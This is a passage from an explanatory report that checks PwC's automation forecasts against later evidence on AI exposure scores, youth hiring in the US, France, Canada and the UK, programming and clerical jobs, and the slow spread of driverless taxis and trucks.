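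PwC's use of education as an input to its model is the least important cause. It probably widened the estimated gap between graduates and other workers, though only rerunning the model without the education variables could show by how much. It cannot have created the gap, because Muro and colleagues found the same pattern in January 2019 using McKinsey's assessments instead of PwC's model.

PwC reported that countries with more jobs requiring a high level of education had lower estimated automation rates, with a correlation of −0.55. This supporting evidence is weaker because the model used those education requirements to estimate the rates, so some correlation was to be expected regardless of what the technology could do.

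### Where the studies agree, and who might gain

PwC's most distinctive forecast for the 2020s concerned clerical jobs, and the exposure studies support it with different methods and a different technology. PwC also expected automation to affect finance first, and the Department for Education found finance to be the most exposed sector. Among young employees, the department found that women's qualifications had led to more exposed jobs than men's, with average scores of 0.34 for women and 0.06 for men. PwC had likewise expected automation to affect women more at first.

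PwC also warned in its 2018 report that "highly educated men in analytical jobs" could be relatively vulnerable in the short term, along with highly educated women doing clerical tasks. In its model, the algorithm wave affected men with low or medium qualifications least, because computation made up less of their work. For men, the link between less education and higher risk was therefore partly reversed at the start of PwC's timeline. PwC expected this reversal to be brief and small, as the whole wave covered only about 3% of jobs across the 29 countries. Later studies found the analysts and programmers PwC had in mind to be among the workers most exposed to AI.

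Exposed graduates may also benefit. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) adjusted the Felten index for how far AI is likely to complement workers in each occupation rather than replace them. Professionals and managers were the most exposed before the adjustment, but AI was also more likely to complement their work, so their risk of displacement was lower than their exposure suggested. This is close to PwC's argument that graduates would supervise the new systems and so earn more. If the IMF is right, PwC underestimated how much AI would change graduate work but could still be right that graduates would lose fewer jobs.

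That depends on how employers and customers respond, which exposure scores leave out. If AI halves the time needed to draft a contract, a law firm could lower its prices and draft more contracts, or it could employ fewer lawyers. Newer measures leave this out too. *Which jobs are at risk from AI*, by the Indian think tank CSEP, assesses an online dashboard by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that uses AI to score occupations. CSEP considers the dashboard a useful first look at how AI could reshape digital work, but points out that its scores don't account for changes in demand or for regulatory barriers. The dashboard also gives everyone in an occupation the same score, as Frey and Osborne's estimates did.

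## Hiring since ChatGPT and the spread of driverless vehicles

Exposure scores don't measure how employers respond to AI. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have looked for that response by comparing employment and hiring in more and less exposed occupations. They have found no widespread job losses. But in the US and France, young people's job prospects have worsened most in the exposed occupations, and economists disagree about how much AI has contributed.

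### Young workers in exposed US jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from the records of ADP, a US payroll processor. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to track 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into fifths by GPT-4's ratings on the middle exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs*.

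Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 in the rest. About half of this 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, though it is often quoted as if it were a fall in employment. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%.

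Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment rose by about 6% across the whole sample, and by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left or lost jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed fifth of occupations as in the least exposed fifth. A firm can cut a job this way without dismissing anyone, by not replacing a junior employee who leaves.

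Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on whether people's requests to its Claude models mostly replace human work or complement it. In occupations where the share of requests that replace human work was one standard deviation higher, employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower. The link weakened with each older age group. Among workers over 40, complementary use was associated with slightly higher employment. This is the best evidence in the study that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why a general hiring slowdown would follow how people use Claude.

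### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Two Google economists, Iscenko and Millet (2026), called the AI diagnosis "flawed" in response to an earlier version of the study, which had reported a 16% decline using a different calculation. On the newer calculation, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and has since grown to 19%.

Higher interest rates are one rival explanation. US rates rose sharply in 2022, starting before ChatGPT's release, and could have hurt exposed occupations more if their employers depended on cheap borrowing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. They also adjusted for working from home and for the share of workers with a college education. For 22- to 25-year-olds, the table shows how far employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, in percentage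 points.

| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| College education | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates explain little of the gap, which kept widening long after rates had peaked. Adjusting for education, by contrast, halves the gap in one sample and removes more than two thirds of it in the other. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

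This result is hard to interpret. Occupations that employ many graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is good at knowledge that people learn from books and courses, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect from the estimate. There is a similar gap among young workers in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that education isn't the whole explanation.

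The pandemic also complicates the comparison. More and less exposed occupations followed different trends before ChatGPT, especially around 2020, when office work was better protected than work in shops or restaurants. Some of the later decline could therefore be a return to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and have since fallen below it.

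They call their findings descriptive and don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. They also warn that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample includes few very small firms and overrepresents exposed occupations.

### France and Canada

French researchers found a similar pattern in hiring. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people had fallen more since the end of 2022 in occupations whose tasks generative AI can more easily do or assist with. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among 21- to 29-year-olds. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs.

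The 75,000 figure measures the fall in hiring, not the number of jobs lost. Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending as well, so part of the fall reflects people staying in their jobs and leaving fewer posts to fill. They also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported using AI intensively and other firms.

Statistics Canada reached a more sceptical conclusion in a study released in late October 2026. Its researchers used labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and separated jobs where AI might replace workers from jobs where it was more likely to help them. They found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left or lost jobs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

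The Canadian figures for workers aged 15 to 29 show the opposite pattern to the American ones. In jobs with low exposure to AI, the hiring rate fell from 4.0% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs more vulnerable to replacement by AI, it fell only from 3.2% to 3.0%. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said US tariffs and swings in immigration and population growth also influenced the job market.

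The hiring rate in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, a proportionally larger fall than in either of those youth groups. Mehdi suggested that firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, when the rate rose above 5%. The rate had already halved by the time ChatGPT was released, so generative AI cannot explain that earlier fall. The later fall is harder to attribute, since having too many programmers and having AI coding tools would both lead firms to recruit less.

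The US and Canadian studies probably disagree partly because they counted different groups of people. The US sample consists of full-time employees, and the gap is concentrated among those aged 22 to 25. At ages 26 to 30 it is much smaller, and not statistically significant in one of the two samples. The Canadian group covers ages 15 to 29, so its teenagers and workers in their late twenties would dilute an effect on people starting office careers.

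The Bank of Canada and Statistics Canada can also reach different conclusions about the same labour market without either being wrong, because they measure exposure and outcomes differently. The Bank of Canada used an index from the Inter-American Development Bank and found that unemployed people's chances of finding work had worsened for highly exposed workers relative to less exposed ones. Statistics Canada's hiring rates cover everyone who starts a job, and its exposure classification also accounts for whether AI complements the work.

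None of the three national studies found a large loss of total employment or mass dismissals. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), an earlier Statistics Canada paper, found that employment had generally grown up to December 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. These findings fit PwC's expectation of little net change in jobs, though it is still early for AI to have had a large effect.

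### PwC's own data on UK job adverts

PwC now tracks hiring in its AI Jobs Barometers, which analyse online job adverts. *AI Jobs Barometer* (2024) used half a billion adverts from 15 countries, and *The Fearless Future* (2025) used close to a billion from six continents. Instead of using its 2018 risk scores, PwC ranks occupations by the Felten index, which is based on the human abilities a job requires. Many professional jobs that PwC had considered among the safest from automation therefore count as highly exposed in the Barometers.

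PwC found in the 2025 edition that, between 2019 and 2024, UK job adverts grew by an average of 50% in occupations less exposed to AI and 12% in more exposed ones. With an index specific to generative AI, the figures were 47% and 17%. Adverts still increased in most of the highly exposed occupations. Globally, PwC associated AI with "gentler growth" in job numbers and no sharp declines.

The UK gap in job adverts began too early for generative AI to be its original cause. PwC's charts show adverts for the most exposed quarter of occupations growing more slowly from around 2018, and the gap widening after 2020. Staff shortages after the pandemic and the end of free movement from the EU probably contributed by increasing adverts for cleaning, care and catering jobs, which have low exposure scores.

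Adverts are also an imperfect measure of hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may lead employers to post more vacancies that they have less intention of filling. PwC also does not break down its UK figures by age, so they cannot show whether beginners are worse affected. According to a review from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in both the US and the UK, beginning in 2022.

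The education a job requires was the most important variable in PwC's original model. The Barometer reports that in the more exposed half of UK occupations, the share of adverts asking for a degree fell from 64% in 2019 to 56% in 2024, while in the less exposed half it hardly changed. If employers stop asking for degrees in the jobs AI is changing most, a degree requirement becomes a poorer guide to how safe a job is.

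Demand for AI skills has created few jobs so far. UK job adverts asking for these skills peaked at 188,000 in 2022 and fell to 126,000 in 2024, when they made up 1.4% of all job adverts. PwC had expected few of the new jobs to be in technology, so the small number does not contradict its forecast.

### Clerical, programming and entry-level jobs

The deadline has not yet passed for PwC's forecast that 49% of clerical jobs would be at high risk of automation by the late 2020s, up from 10% early in the decade. Studies of jobs' exposure to AI suggest that the technology is advancing as forecast, but its effect on employment is less clear. Statistics Canada found no broad fall in hiring among workers whom AI might replace, a group in which it included data-entry clerks. In US customer service, where the work is often similar to clerical work, SIEPR reports that employment has fallen among the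 youngest workers and held steady or grown among older ones.

PwC's remark about a "decreased need for many programming languages" also belonged to the augmentation wave, which runs to the late 2020s. PwC was right that machines would take over much routine programming, and this happened early. AI systems' scores on software engineering benchmarks rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024, according to figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite. But AI coding tools write in the same languages that programmers use, so those languages are still needed, though there is less need for a person to write every line. PwC did not say how many programmers would lose work. The fall in Canadian coding jobs does not show how many have lost work to AI, because it may partly reflect earlier over-hiring.

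PwC's 2021 report hinted that entry-level jobs may be easier to automate, and hiring since 2022 gives this idea more support. The US and French findings fit it, but the Canadian ones do not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that entry-level jobs are easier to automate because junior staff often do work that follows set procedures and is easy to check, while experienced staff rely on unwritten knowledge picked up in practice.

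That explanation complicates PwC's forecast for graduates. PwC expected them to be safer partly because more of them hold senior posts that need judgement, and the US figures for experienced workers are consistent with this. But a 23-year-old graduate does not yet hold such a post. Exposed jobs are also more likely to require a degree, which means many of the young people missing out on them will be graduates. PwC gave a single low risk figure for everyone with a degree, so its forecast could not distinguish new graduates from experienced ones.

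### Driverless taxis and trucks

PwC placed driving in the autonomy wave, which runs to the mid-2030s, so today's driverless vehicles can show only whether the technology is progressing. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. By late 2025 it had about 2,500 cars across several US cities. The Chinese technology company Baidu said in 2025 that it had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles, most of them in Chinese cities such as Wuhan.

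Rules for driverless vehicles differ from state to state in the US, and Chinese cities issue their own permits. Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, but the government planned to bring it fully into force only in the second half of 2027. In June 2025, the government said companies would be able to run small pilots of driverless taxi and bus-like services from spring 2026.

Driverless trucks have spread more slowly. The US company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Hawksworth described a similar arrangement in 2017, when he gave the example of a self-driving lorry with a human safeguard, although he expected the caution to come from regulators and the public.

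Fleets of this size are too small to affect national employment figures for drivers. The US alone has more than two million heavy-truck drivers. Driverless vehicles would have to spread far more widely for UK transport and storage to lose a net 22% of its jobs by 2037, as PwC forecast.

PwC was right that AI would take over routine office tasks and programming on a large scale before driving. It was wrong about writing, which it had treated as a skill that protected professionals. The order also depends on whether one counts the first working service or widespread use. Waymo was carrying passengers in Phoenix without a driver two years before ChatGPT appeared, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite studies in which close to half of US workers now use AI. People can use a language model on a computer they already own, while a driverless taxi service needs more vehicles and local permission for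 each new city. Such legal and practical obstacles, which PwC's model left out, largely explain why driving has come later.
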